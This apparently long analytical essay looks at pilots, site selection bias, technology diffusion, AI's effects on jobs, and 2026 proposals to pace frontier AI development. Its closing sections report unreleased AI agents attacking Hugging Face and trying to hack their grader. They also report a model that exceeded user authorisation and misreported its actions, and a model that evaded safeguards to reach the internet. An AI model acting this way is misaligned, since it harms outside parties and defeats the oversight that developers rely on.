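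A pilot can still teach a government a lot about how to carry out a policy it has already decided to adopt. These pilots were useful in that respect, because nobody had an established method for working out how large each person's budget should be, and the test sites had to develop one.

Another programme, the Whole System Demonstrators, tested equipment for monitoring patients at home in a randomised trial with over 6,000 participants. Some local managers had applied because they already had experience with the equipment and expected to show others how to use it. Alongside the trial, the Department of Health paid for a network that encouraged health service organisations to consider investing in the same technology. Ettelt concludes in *Policy experiments* that the experiments in these programmes had limited effect on policy decisions.

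### China's policy experiments

Even officials who sincerely want to know whether a policy works can be misled if they test it in unusual places. The largest study of this problem concerns China, where the central government has often tried policies in a few localities before extending them to the whole country. Its database covers 633 experiments that 98 central ministries and commissions started between 1980 and 2020, according to *Policy Experimentation in China*, a Becker Friedman Institute summary of the research.

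An earlier version of Wang and Yang's *Policy Experimentation in China* reported that test sites were more economically developed than other places in more than 80% of the Chinese policy experiments studied. Wang and Yang (2025) also report that local politicians put extra effort into making the experiments succeed, which nobody could repeat during the national rollout. The central government did not fully allow for either problem when it interpreted the results.

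A hypothetical example shows how large the error can be. Suppose a training scheme raises incomes by 6% in the richest fifth of counties and by 1% in the rest. If all the counties have the same population, the average gain is

$$0.2 \times 6\% + 0.8 \times 1\% = 2\%$$

A pilot in rich counties alone would show a gain of 6%, or perhaps 7% if local officials worked unusually hard. Adding more rich counties would make the estimate more precise, but it would still be three times too high.

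The error also affects which policies the country adopts. A ministry that tests its ideas in rich places will tend to keep the ones that suit rich places. Wang and Yang found that localities resembling the test sites benefited most when a policy became national, so experimentation may have favoured the richer parts of China.

### An energy-saving letter tested 111 times

Researchers can rarely measure this kind of site selection bias directly, because doing so requires many careful tests of the same programme. Allcott (2015), in *Site Selection Bias in Program Evaluation*, found a suitable case in Opower, an American firm that worked with electricity companies to send households letters comparing their energy use with their neighbours' and suggesting ways to save energy. By February 2013, Opower had run 111 randomised trials involving 8.6 million households.

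Allcott used the first ten trials, which covered 508,000 households, to predict the savings in the next 101. Even after he adjusted for differences between households in the early and later sites, the predictions were too high by 0.41 to 0.66 percentage points. Press reports put the usual saving at about 2%, so the error was between a fifth and a third of that figure. In a national programme, an error of that size would be worth $560 million to $920 million of electricity.

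Each of the early trials was sound. Random assignment ensured that the households that received letters were comparable with those at the same site that did not. To extend the result to other sites, researchers need a further assumption:

$$D \perp \big(Y(1)-Y(0)\big) \mid X$$

Here D indicates whether a household is in a test site, Y(1) and Y(0) are its energy use with and without the letters, and X is everything the researchers know about the household. Households with the same X must respond to the letters equally, on average, whether or not they are in a test site.

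The Opower trials broke this assumption. Companies with wealthy, environmentally minded customers were more likely to adopt the programme, and those customers responded more strongly to it. Investor-owned companies tended to wait until others had shown that it worked, and then got weaker results, perhaps because their customers paid less attention to them. Companies also often sent the first letters to the households in their area that used the most energy and had the most to save.

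In an even earlier experiment, researchers hung similar comparisons on the doors of about 300 homes in a wealthy Californian suburb and found effects three to six times larger than those in Opower's first ten trials. So the measured effect shrank each time the programme reached a wider group. Allcott doubted that even all 111 trials could give an unbiased prediction for the whole country.

He thought it sensible for a company that can send only so many letters to start with the households most likely to respond. He also didn't recommend giving up on randomised trials, since results from trials elsewhere still predicted a site's savings better than non-randomised studies of the site itself. The bias can also run the other way if the organisations most willing to try a new programme already have other good ones and so gain less from it.

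Allcott describes a more serious case in medicine. Two large trials in the 1990s tested an operation to treat hardened arteries in the neck, and admitted only hospitals and surgeons that had low death rates and experience with the operation. After the trials found it fairly effective, its use nearly doubled. But death rates were significantly higher at hospitals outside the trials, and some of their patients might have done better on drugs.

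The early users of a staged AI release differ from later ones, as they do in government pilots and with new consumer technology. In Project Glasswing, Mozilla's quick repairs to Firefox were a poor guide to what volunteer-run software projects could manage with the same model. If New York lets schools volunteer for its classroom AI pilots, the most enthusiastic principals will probably come forward first. The city could avoid much of this problem by choosing at random from all its high schools. Some of the chosen schools might run the pilot badly, which would be useful to know before a wider rollout.

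### The farm trials of modified crops

In the late 1990s companies hoped to sell British farmers beet, oilseed rape and maize that were genetically modified to survive powerful weedkillers. A farmer could spray the whole field and kill every plant except the crop. Critics, including the government's wildlife adviser, English Nature, worried that fields with fewer weeds might support fewer of the insects and birds that feed on weeds and their seeds.

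The UK government set up a research programme, the farm-scale evaluations, with an industry group in 1998. The scientists who ran the trials answered to an independent scientific committee, according to *The field-scale evaluation of herbicide-tolerant genetically modified crops conducted in the UK*. Companies held back commercial planting during the trials.

The scientists decided in advance to test the hypothesis that how farmers managed the modified crops would make no difference to the number and variety of wild plants and invertebrates. Farmers grew modified and conventional crops next to each other, and scientists regularly counted the weeds and insects in both, according to Times Higher Education's *New report questions scientific validity of UK GM crop trials* (2003). Because the two crops shared soil and weather, a consistent difference in wildlife probably came from how farmers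 managed them.

The results came out in October 2003. Modified beet and oilseed rape reduced the variety of wildlife in and around the fields, while modified maize increased it, Walgate reported in *Mixed results in GM crop trial*. In January 2004 the government's advisers warned that growing the beet and the spring-sown rape as in the trials would harm the environment (SeedQuest, *Farm-scale evaluation results*, 2004). In March ministers agreed "in principle" to commercial planting of the maize from spring 2005 at the earliest, according to 4NI's *Beckett receives results of three-year long GM trials*. They did not approve the other two crops.

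The maize result was the least secure. Farmers had sprayed the conventional maize with atrazine, a weedkiller that the European Union had banned, so the modified crop had done better than a form of farming that would soon be illegal. BioCentury reported in *U.K. releases anti-GMO report* (2004) that Parliament's Environmental Audit Committee called the comparison invalid and wanted the crop retested before it was grown commercially. A few weeks later the developer, Bayer, dropped its plans to sell the maize in Britain.

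Some critics objected to holding the trials at all, and spiked's *GM crop trials* argued that the government had spent four years and £5.9 million avoiding a decision. The trials left most of the dispute unresolved, because many opponents disliked genetic modification for reasons the trials did not test, and the scientists warned against extending the results to other risks, traits or farming systems. But the trials did answer the question they were designed for, and two of the three answers were unfavourable to companies that had helped to set them up.

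### Facial recognition in London

Between 2016 and 2019, London's Metropolitan Police ran ten trials of live facial recognition. Cameras scanned the faces of passers-by, and software compared them with a watchlist of people the police were looking for. When the software found a possible match, officers decided whether to stop the person.

Pete Fussey and Daragh Murray of the University of Essex watched the last six trials from start to finish. In their *Independent Report on the London Metropolitan Police Service's Trial of Live Facial Recognition Technology* (Fussey and Murray, 2019), they followed up 42 matches.

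| What happened after the match | Number |
|---|---|
| Officers judged that it was not credible | 16 |
| Officers tried to stop the person but failed, usually because of the crowd | 4 |
| Officers stopped the person and the match was wrong | 14 |
| Officers stopped the person and the match was right | 8 |

Only 8 of the 42 matches (19%) were verifiably correct. The press reported this as an 81% error rate, which the evidence does not establish, because nobody checked the identity of the 20 people officers did not stop, and some of those matches may have been right. The evidence is clearer for the 22 people officers stopped, of whom 14 (64%) were the wrong person. A human check was supposed to prevent this, but in these cases officers had looked at the match and believed it.

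The police put the error rate at 0.1%, which Verdict explains is the number of wrong matches divided by the total number of people scanned. By that measure, a system that scanned 10,000 people and flagged ten, all of them wrongly, would also have an error rate of 0.1%. The figure helps to show how likely a passer-by is to be flagged by mistake, but not how far an officer should trust a match.

Fussey and Murray were more troubled by the design of the trials. The police had a clear plan for measuring the software's technical performance, but not for finding out whether it was useful in policing. Police documents mixed research aims with operational ones, such as reassuring communities that the police were using innovative methods. The earliest document the researchers obtained that set out a legal basis was dated July 2018, after five of the trials. Fussey and Murray thought a court might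 well find the trials unlawful.

The police kept a log of lessons from the trials, tightened the criteria for the watchlist, and introduced better software and cameras. These changes improved how they used facial recognition but did not settle whether they should use it. Britain's Biometrics Commissioner, an independent official who oversaw police use of such data, told Parliament in 2019 that he was not sure he and the police meant the same thing by "trial". To him, a trial ended with a decision, based on the evidence, about whether to go ahead. The police, he said, tended to see it as a chance to try the technology before using it operationally.

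The police declined to comment on the report before publication. Afterwards, a senior officer, Duncan Ball, called its tone "negative and unbalanced" and said the trials had succeeded in finding wanted offenders (Thompson, 2019, *MPS facial recognition system inaccurate in four out of five cases*). The force began operational use in early 2020. In one deployment at Oxford Circus, the system scanned 8,600 faces and produced eight matches, only one of them a wanted person, according to The Verge Today's *London's Metropolitan Police scanned 8,600 people's faces without their consent last week*. By the police's own measure, the error rate was about 0.08%, little better than in the trials.

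### From trial to permanent use

The technology seems to have become far more accurate since then. In *Met wins judicial review over use of Live Facial Recognition*, the Metropolitan Police say the cameras scanned more than three million faces in a year and produced 12 false alerts, none of which led to an arrest. That is an error rate of 0.0004%, about 250 times lower than the rate they gave in 2019. They also cite independent testing by the National Physical Laboratory, which found the system accurate and balanced across ethnic groups and sexes at the settings they use. They have made more than 2,100 arrests with it since the start of 2024.

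A rare mistake can still be serious for the person involved. In February 2024 the system confused Shaun Thompson, a community worker, with his brother, who was on the watchlist. Officers questioned him and threatened to arrest him when he refused to give his fingerprints. He and Silkie Carlo, the director of the campaign group Big Brother Watch, challenged the force's policy in court.

The claimants lost in April 2026. The judges found that the September 2024 policy set clear enough limits on where the police could use the cameras and whom they could look for. But the ruling does not vindicate the trials. According to the court's summary of *The King (Shaun Thompson and Silkie Carlo) v The Commissioner of Police* (High Court of Justice, 2026), the case concerned only the 2024 policy, not whether facial recognition was a good policing tool. The judges refused to admit expert reports that dealt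 partly with the technology's effectiveness, because that was not the legal issue.

After the ruling, the head of the force, Mark Rowley, said that the question was no longer whether to use the technology but "why we would choose not to". This puts the burden of proof on anyone who wants to stop using it. Miles Brundage had made a similar complaint about OpenAI's safety philosophy. Rowley also said that around 80% of Londoners supported the technology's use. In a 2019 survey that Fussey and Murray cite, 57% found police use acceptable. The questions may have differed. If support did grow, it could be because the technology improved or because people got used to it.

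In a newer pilot, from October 2025 to March 2026, London police used live facial recognition cameras fixed to street furniture in Croydon, in the south of the city. SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026) reports that more than 470,000 people passed the cameras and officers made 173 arrests, or about one for every 2,700 people. By June the pilot had led the force to decide to put similar cameras in the West End and Soho before the end of the year.

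The force also reported a 10.5% fall in crime in the area compared with the previous year. That figure alone cannot show that the cameras worked, because crime may have fallen in similar areas without them. If the police chose Croydon after an unusually bad year, some improvement was likely anyway. Comparing paired areas with and without cameras, as the farm trials compared paired crops, would have been a much better test.

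In November 2026 the government promised a specific law on police facial recognition, an independent watchdog and a code of practice. According to the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), the watchdog could in extreme cases ask a court to stop a force that broke the rules using the technology. Fussey and Murray had pointed out the lack of explicit legal authority more than seven years earlier. Meanwhile, the government had spent £11 million on tripling the number of facial recognition vans in England and Wales.

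### Trials that could have ended in refusal

The main difference between the farm trials and the police trials was that, if nobody made a decision, police use of facial recognition could go ahead but commercial planting of modified crops could not. Companies needed approval before planting, while the police believed they already had the legal power to use facial recognition. An unfavourable report could stop the police only if they accepted it, or if a court or Parliament intervened.

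The farm scientists also measured a harm that ministers were willing to treat as a reason for refusing the crop. The police measured accuracy, but do not appear to have decided beforehand how many mistaken stops would be too many. They also had a reason to continue because the trials were already producing arrests, whereas a farmer with one experimental field lost little if the government turned the crop down.

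A rigorous method alone would not have changed this. The Individual Budgets pilots used random assignment, which usually gives stronger evidence than comparing neighbouring fields, but their results could no longer stop the policy once the minister had announced it.

A refusal in 2019 could have lasted only until the system was more accurate, so it would not necessarily have prevented the thousands of later arrests that the police could cite against it. London's policing ethics panel had suggested testing the system first in simulated conditions, on people who had agreed to take part. Police evaluators tried a volunteer-only test in April 2019 and told Fussey and Murray that its artificial setting offered only limited lessons for real policing. That is a fair objection to relying on volunteers alone, but the police could have used such a test to measure false matches before officers stopped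 14 people who had been wrongly matched.

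## How fast use spreads and whether familiarity becomes acceptance

The first users of a product on general sale differ from later ones, even though nobody selects them. In the 1950s, researchers studying American agriculture noticed that the first farmers to try something new had larger farms, more education and more money than their neighbours, and were more willing to take risks. The sociologist Everett Rogers made such findings famous in his 1962 book *Diffusion of Innovations*. He called the first 2.5% of adopters innovators and the next 13.5% early adopters, followed by an early majority, a late majority and laggards.

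The share of people who have adopted a product usually follows an S-shaped curve over time. It rises slowly while only adventurous people are interested, steeply once others copy them, and slowly again when few people are left to adopt it.

### The Bass model

In 1969 Frank Bass, an American marketing scholar, put this pattern into an equation:

$$\frac{dF}{dt} = (p + qF)(1 - F)$$

F is the share of eventual adopters who already have the product, so 1 − F is the share still to come. Each year, some of the remaining people adopt on their own initiative or because of advertising, at a rate p. Others adopt because they see people using it, at a rate qF, which grows as the product spreads. Averaged over many products, p is about 0.03 and q about 0.38. Starting from zero, the solution is

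$$F(t) = \frac{1 - e^{-(p+q)t}}{1 + \frac{q}{p}\,e^{-(p+q)t}}$$

With these values, 3.6% of eventual adopters have the product after one year. New adoptions peak after ln(q/p)/(p + q), or about 6.2 years, when 46% of eventual adopters have it. We can also use the equation to calculate how many adopters up to a given date acted on their own initiative and how many copied others.

| Years since launch | Share who have adopted | Share of these who acted on their own initiative |
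|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.6% | 82% |
| 3 | 15% | 56% |
| 6 | 44% | 34% |
| 10 | 81% | 24% |

A developer that reviews a product after one year is therefore studying mostly self-starters, who will eventually make up only 21% of its users. Suppose the product harms 1% of self-starters and 5% of the people who copy them. The developer would measure a harm rate of 1.7% in the first year, but the eventual rate would be 4.2%, another case of site selection bias. Waiting would improve the estimate but runs into Collingridge's dilemma, because even after six years the measured rate would be only 3.6%, and by then 44% of eventual users would have the product.

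The example assumes that self-starters and copiers are different kinds of people. Bass's equation doesn't require this, but Rogers's evidence makes it plausible. The equation doesn't determine the direction of the error either, since adventurous users may also take more risks with a product than cautious ones.

It also counts only whether people have adopted a technology, not how much they use it. Comin, Hobijn and Rovito, in *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*, found that technologies don't follow the usual S-curve once you account for how intensively people use them. This matters for AI because someone who asked a chatbot for a recipe last year and someone who delegates half a job to it both count as users.

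### Decades between countries

*An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) estimates that countries adopted 15 technologies an average of 45 years after their invention, based on data from 166 countries over two centuries. Later papers covering more technologies give similar averages. *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere* (2022) estimates 42 years for 25 technologies, and *How do new technologies diffuse*, which added newer digital and energy technologies, estimates 41 years for 31.

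Comin and Hobijn found that newer technologies spread faster than older ones, which these averages don't show. Comin, Hobijn and Rovito found that countries had converged three times as fast on technologies developed since 1925 as on earlier ones. Even after technologies arrive, developing economies use them about half as intensively as advanced economies do, according to *How do new technologies diffuse*.

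A country that received a technology 45 years late could study what had gone wrong elsewhere. Late adopters have much less of this advantage with chatbots, because anyone with a phone and an internet connection can use one soon after its release. Countries will probably still differ for years in how deeply their firms and public services use AI, and most of any remaining time to adapt would come from those differences.

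### How many people and firms use AI

In February 2026, 49% of American adults said they used AI chatbots, up from 33% in the summer of 2024, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026). About 24% used them daily. ChatGPT alone had reached 44% of adults a little over three years after its launch. A product following the average Bass curve would need six years to reach 44% of its *eventual* users, and for most products those users never include every adult. Chatbots had some advantages over the refrigerators and televisions studied in early diffusion research, because they were free to try and needed no delivery.

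Firms have been slower. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* cites a Census Bureau survey in which fewer than one in five American firms used AI in any capacity. Yet 38% of employed adults told Pew they used chatbots for tasks at work. The figures are compatible because the Census survey counts a small shop and a huge bank as one firm each, and because some employees start using chatbots before their employer does.

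The best evidence on how fast use spreads comes from Denmark, where Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, surveyed 25,000 workers in 11 occupations where chatbots are especially useful, including teaching, accounting and software development. Where employers did not encourage chatbot use, provide a chatbot or offer training, 41% of workers had still used one at work, but only 7% did so daily. Where employers did all three, 93% had used one and 28% used one daily. So people try chatbots without much help, but regular use depends partly on managers' decisions, which take longer.

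### What has happened to jobs

In October 2025, the Budget Lab at Yale, a policy research centre, found no discernible disruption to the overall labour market in the 33 months after ChatGPT's launch, according to Axios' *The jobs crisis is bigger than AI* (2025). The researchers tracked how workers were distributed across occupations and found a pattern similar to that in the early years of the personal computer and the internet.

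To look for effects on individual workers, Humlum and Vestergaard linked their survey to official Danish records and compared how earnings and hours changed after November 2022 for chatbot users and similar non-users. The average difference was almost exactly zero, and they could rule out effects larger than 2%. But some users had taken on new tasks, such as checking AI output, and teachers who had never used a chatbot reported extra work detecting students' use of one.

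Their records end in December 2024, though, and comparing users with non-users cannot reveal an effect that is the same for both groups. For example, if AI leads firms to hire fewer junior accountants, those who use it and those who don't will both struggle to find work.

Young Americans seem to be struggling. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses payroll records covering between 3.5 and 5 million employees a month. From November 2022 to June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the rest. Their employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81), up from a 15% shortfall a year earlier. Experienced workers had no comparable gap.

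Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim to have shown that AI caused this. The trends in exposed and other occupations had already diverged somewhat before ChatGPT, the gap shrinks after adjusting for education, and it is smaller in national surveys. However, the gap kept widening long after interest rates peaked, and the losses are concentrated where people use AI to do tasks for them. Both findings count against the rival explanation that higher interest rates discouraged hiring from 2022.

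In Denmark, Humlum and Vestergaard found the same decline among young workers in exposed occupations, but it was no worse at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use. This counts against the simplest explanation, that a firm buys AI and stops hiring juniors. Firms could still be limiting hiring because they expect AI to do the work soon.

Other research from 2026 points in both directions:

- Kaymak (2026), in *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI*, found that unemployment had risen more in exposed occupations, especially among the young, because people were taking longer to find work. They were not losing jobs any faster.
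- Borovičková and Macaluso (2026), in *Aggregate or Structural*, called AI exposure an important but not dominant factor. Less-exposed workers accounted for about half of the overall fall in the rate at which people found jobs.
- *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, found that employment among new graduates with the most exposed degrees initially fell by 5 percentage points and their earnings by 13%.
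- Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no unusual rise in graduate unemployment in the summer of 2026, even after counting people who wanted a job but weren't actively looking.

The last two findings conflict less than they appear to. If a fifth of graduates had the degrees most exposed to AI and their employment fell by 5 percentage points, employment among all graduates would fall by only 1 point, which is easy to miss in a general survey. AI has probably made it harder for some young people to start a career, but how much of the difficulty is due to AI is still uncertain.

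For staged deployment, how long it takes to detect an effect matters as much as what the effect is. Brynjolfsson and colleagues first reported the gap in August 2025, almost three years after ChatGPT's launch and in the same month that OpenAI released GPT-5. A government that began designing help for young workers then had already lost that time, and it still could not be sure what it was responding to. OpenAI had also made ChatGPT available to nearly everyone at once, which left researchers without an obvious comparison group.

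### Does slow diffusion itself give society time?

Some researchers argue that society will have time to adapt to AI regardless of what AI companies do. *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan's presentation of his work with fellow computer scientist Sayash Kapoor, describes four stages in a technology's development and spread. Researchers invent a method, such as language models, and people then build products with it, such as AI code editors. Early adoption comes next, followed by a slower phase in which people and organisations adapt how they live and work.

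The argument depends on each step having its own speed limit. When a better model comes out, a hospital has to find a reliable product, test it, train staff and work out who is liable for mistakes before it can replace its procedures. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI's benefits and risks arise mainly when people deploy it, so even a sudden leap in capability would leave many later points at which to intervene. They note that almost a year after ChatGPT first offered models that reason at length, fewer than 1% of users used them on any given day. Many everyday questions don't need such a model, so the figure somewhat overstates the delay, but it shows how far use can trail capability. In November 2025, OpenAI similarly called the gap between how most people used AI and what it could do "immense".

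If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, staged release gives society little extra time to adapt to effects that depend on whole organisations changing, because organisations change more slowly than any release schedule. The labour market mostly fits their account. Half of American adults use chatbots, yet overall employment shows no sign of large-scale losses.

Their argument is much weaker for harms that need few users. Suppose 5,000 criminal groups could use a new AI attack tool, and they adopt it no faster than the average product in Bass's model. Even at that rate, 180 groups (3.6%) would have it after a year. These groups don't need to retrain a workforce or satisfy a regulator, and each can attack thousands of organisations.

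Slow diffusion also delays defence. A bank that takes three years to introduce AI into its security department avoids making its own mistakes with AI during that time, but it is still exposed to other people's use of it. Narayanan and Kapoor favour making society more resilient. The attacks of autumn 2026 partly support that approach, since ordinary good security would have stopped nearly all of them, but good security habits also take time to spread.

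Emotional dependence on chatbots is another exception because it affects many people without any institution having to change first. In Pew's survey, 10% of adults used chatbots for emotional support and 4%, or roughly ten million people, for companionship. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* acknowledges that AI companions and the harmful effects of flattering models surprised most observers, and adds that some widely predicted dangers, such as election manipulation, had not occurred. The extra time that slow institutional change provides is of limited use if institutions spend it preparing for the wrong problem.

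A company can also use a powerful model internally before it has any outside customers. OpenAI acknowledged that the world might have to consider slowing development as AI systems come closer to improving themselves. If that self-improvement happens inside a few laboratories, slow adoption by hospitals and banks will provide no protection. *AI is not normal technology* agrees that adoption is slow where safety is critical, but argues that Narayanan and Kapoor understate how much AI could change.

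### Use and concern since 2021

Critics of staged deployment expect early releases to get people used to a technology. In the simplest version of this claim, the more people use AI, the less it should worry them. Pew has asked Americans how they feel about AI since before ChatGPT existed. The table combines Pew's figures on ChatGPT use with figures on attitudes to AI in daily life from *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026).

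| Year | More concerned than excited | More excited than concerned | Have used ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37% | 18% | – |
| 2022 | 38% | 15% | – |
| 2023 | 52% | 10% | 18% |
| 2024 | 51% | 11% | 23% |
| 2025 | 50% | 10% | 34% |
| 2026 | 52% | 9% | 44% |

Concern jumped by 14 points between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, as ChatGPT became famous, and has barely moved since. Use more than doubled over the same three years, although Pew changed the wording of that question in 2026. If familiarity were steadily reducing people's worries, concern should have fallen by now.

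The differences by age are even harder to reconcile with habituation. Adults under 50 are about twice as likely as older people to use ChatGPT, so habituation should have eased their concern more. But among those under 30, the share who were more concerned than excited rose from 42% in 2023 to 55% in 2026, while among people aged 50 to 64 it fell from 59% to 47%.

These are averages for groups, so they can't show whether individual users became calmer while other people became more worried. Some other influence, such as worry about jobs, may also have masked habituation. The share of under-30s who expect AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 61% to 73% in two years. Public opinion might have been even more hostile if fewer people had found chatbots useful. But if habituation fits the data only with added assumptions like these, it is not a good guide to how early releases affect public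 opinion about AI.

### Entrenchment without acceptance

Critics of staged deployment use "normalisation" to mean entrenchment as well as acceptance. Pew's figures are evidence only against acceptance, and a technology can become hard to remove even if nobody comes to like it more.

Suppose an AI tool would save a firm $100,000 a year but cause errors and leaks costing $120,000 a year. The firm would refuse the tool if it knew this in advance. But suppose it learns about the errors only after reorganising its work around the tool, when changing back would cost $200,000. Removing the tool would save $20,000 a year, or $100,000 over five years, which is half the cost of removal. The firm would therefore keep a product it regrets buying, and a survey would correctly record its managers as dissatisfied.

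Danish workplaces are already making investments of this kind. Among employers that encourage chatbots, 61% provide a company version and 39% provide training. About a quarter of the new AI-related tasks that workers described to Humlum and Vestergaard involved fitting chatbots into existing work. Workplaces also come to depend on chatbots, since 85% of users had put the time they saved into other job tasks. An employer that withdrew the chatbot would have to replace those hours or drop some of the work.

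Competition keeps people using AI even when they would prefer that nobody did. A graduate who fears for her career can't protect it by refusing to use chatbots while other applicants use them, and may feel she has to use them more. This would explain why young people are both the heaviest users and increasingly worried. Other people use AI without deciding to. AI summaries appear at the top of search results, and 60% of Americans read them, more than use chatbots.

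Employers sometimes relax a restriction because the risk has fallen, so relaxing one is not always a sign of entrenchment. Many Danish employers restricted ChatGPT at first because they worried about confidential data and wrong answers, but by late 2024 only about 6% of employers in the surveyed occupations banned chatbots. Some had probably bought versions that protected their data better, which is a good reason to lift a ban. Others may have given up on enforcing theirs. Telling these cases apart requires knowing whether the original problem had been solved when the ban ended.

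Public concern can still make entrenched technology easier to restrict, as it did with the school moratoriums in New York and Los Angeles. Those districts could keep teaching without chatbots, so switching back was fairly easy, whereas some GPT-4o users felt they had no substitute. Opinion polls would not have been enough to predict that difference. In Pew's 2026 survey, 63% of Americans thought AI was advancing too quickly, but 67% had little or no confidence in the government to regulate it effectively.

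## Proposals of 2026 for a waiting period between AI models

Surveys and payroll records can measure only the effects of models that people use, and by late 2026 people were not using the strongest ones. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on interviews with more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two companies. The interviewees said that both companies had models far more powerful than any they had released, and that many employees doubted these models were safe to release at all.

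Iterative deployment relies on people encountering each model fairly soon after a company builds it. If the company keeps its best models to itself, schools and legislatures will be adapting to less capable ones. Two proposals from late 2026 are relevant here. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants companies to wait before using a new model to help build the next one, and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel wants the public to have access to the model during the wait.

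### The gap between internal and public models

Mills's sources were anonymous, and "many employees" could mean a small share of the staff. But the companies have shown some of what their unreleased models can do. A mathematician at Anthropic used one to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for more than 150 years. Unreleased models also attacked the AI company Hugging Face. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) describes how, in that attack, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the software that was grading them. A model can therefore harm people outside the company before it is released to them.

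Mills reports that people at OpenAI and Anthropic were debating whether to reserve future frontier models for internal use, and whether to train new ones at all. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe", and that it might hold back even if doing so hurt the company.

### What OpenAI learned from GPT-6.1 Astra

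A company can find important faults in a model without releasing it. On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. The model did worse than its predecessor on two internal evaluations, according to *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026). One tested whether the model stayed within what the user had authorised, and the other whether it accurately reported what it had done. These faults mattered more because OpenAI's researchers expected the model to be much better at working without human help, according to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026).

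The tests changed OpenAI's next decision, whereas in 2025 the company released a flattering update to GPT-4o despite its testers' doubts. This change is good evidence that developers can sometimes learn about a model without releasing it. But internal tests mostly find the faults somebody thought to test for. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford welcomed the decision but said testing cannot show everything a model might do in a new situation. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, added that groups of agents can behave in ways that tests of a single agent do not predict. He also said the published information did not show how likely the model was to cause harm.

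Cancelling the launch did not by itself prevent OpenAI from using the model internally. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, quotes Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, as saying that development should be safe whether a model is inside the company or with users. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports that OpenAI also delayed training its most powerful models that month, after an internal model got around security safeguards and gained unauthorised internet access.

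### Amodei's proposal

In his September essay, Amodei asked what anyone would do with the extra time from a slowdown. He thought there had been no good answer in 2023, when people first called for a pause, because the models were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently on their own. Studying them for such faults would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models have these faults, and researchers can learn from them. Amodei believed that even one or two extra years of work on alignment, which means getting AI systems to do what their developers intend, could greatly reduce the danger. He thought society also needed more time for public deliberation.

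Amodei's view partly contradicts OpenAI's 2023 argument for learning from weak systems early. If he is right, years of releasing earlier models taught companies little about the faults that now worry them most. He wants the waiting period mainly for researchers, who could start using it at once, whereas legislatures and schools would first have to find out what they need to adapt to.

Amodei was worried by the attack on Hugging Face and by recursive self-improvement, in which companies use AI models to build better AI models. In November, his *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed a law with five elements: risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators with roughly an employee's access to the company, a speed limit on self-improvement, and broader measures to pace development. The speed limit would be a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a company could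 not use a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. A government agency could lengthen the wait substantially.

Anthropic adopted a 14-day version of the waiting period as an experiment. According to *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026), the company also postponed the main training run for its next models by at least six weeks and paused the general release of new frontier models until its classifiers, which detect attempts at misuse, improve. Together these measures could widen the gap between internal and public models, because Anthropic can use a new model for research after two weeks, while the public must wait until the classifiers improve.

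### How much delay a wait would cause

A 60-day wait does not cost a company 60 days of progress, because its researchers keep working with the previous model. Suppose the new model would let them work s times as fast as the old one. During a wait of w days, they lose

$$w\left(1-\frac{1}{s}\right)$$

days of work at the new speed. If the new model would double their speed, a 60-day wait costs them 30 days. If it would make them only 25% faster, the wait costs 12. The losses then add up over successive models.

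Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, a research group, to estimate that a 60-day wait between models would delay superintelligence by a total of 126 days, and a 14-day wait by 37. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, used the project's modelling to estimate that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Anthropic's six-week training delay would gain only two or three days, because the company's other research continues.

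These estimates are not independent, and Lifland stresses that they are very uncertain. But they are well below Amodei's "extra year or two". If delay grew in proportion to the wait, a full year of delay would require a wait of almost six months for each model. The required wait may be longer, since each day of waiting added less delay in the 60-day case than in the 14-day case.

### Patel's amendment

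*Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models* (Patel, 2026) supports the waiting period but would let a model help build its successor only after at least 90 days in public use. Patel doesn't want companies to release models without safeguards, so the time they need to make a model safe enough for the public would come on top of the 90 days. His rule could therefore slow them much more than Amodei's.

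Patel starts from the premise that a model too dangerous to release to the public is too dangerous to use for building its successor. He compares keeping such a model for internal research to leaving a pit bull at home with a baby because the dog is too dangerous for the park. He argues that if a company's monitors can't catch a model helping someone make a biological weapon, they can't be trusted to catch it sabotaging the training of the next model.

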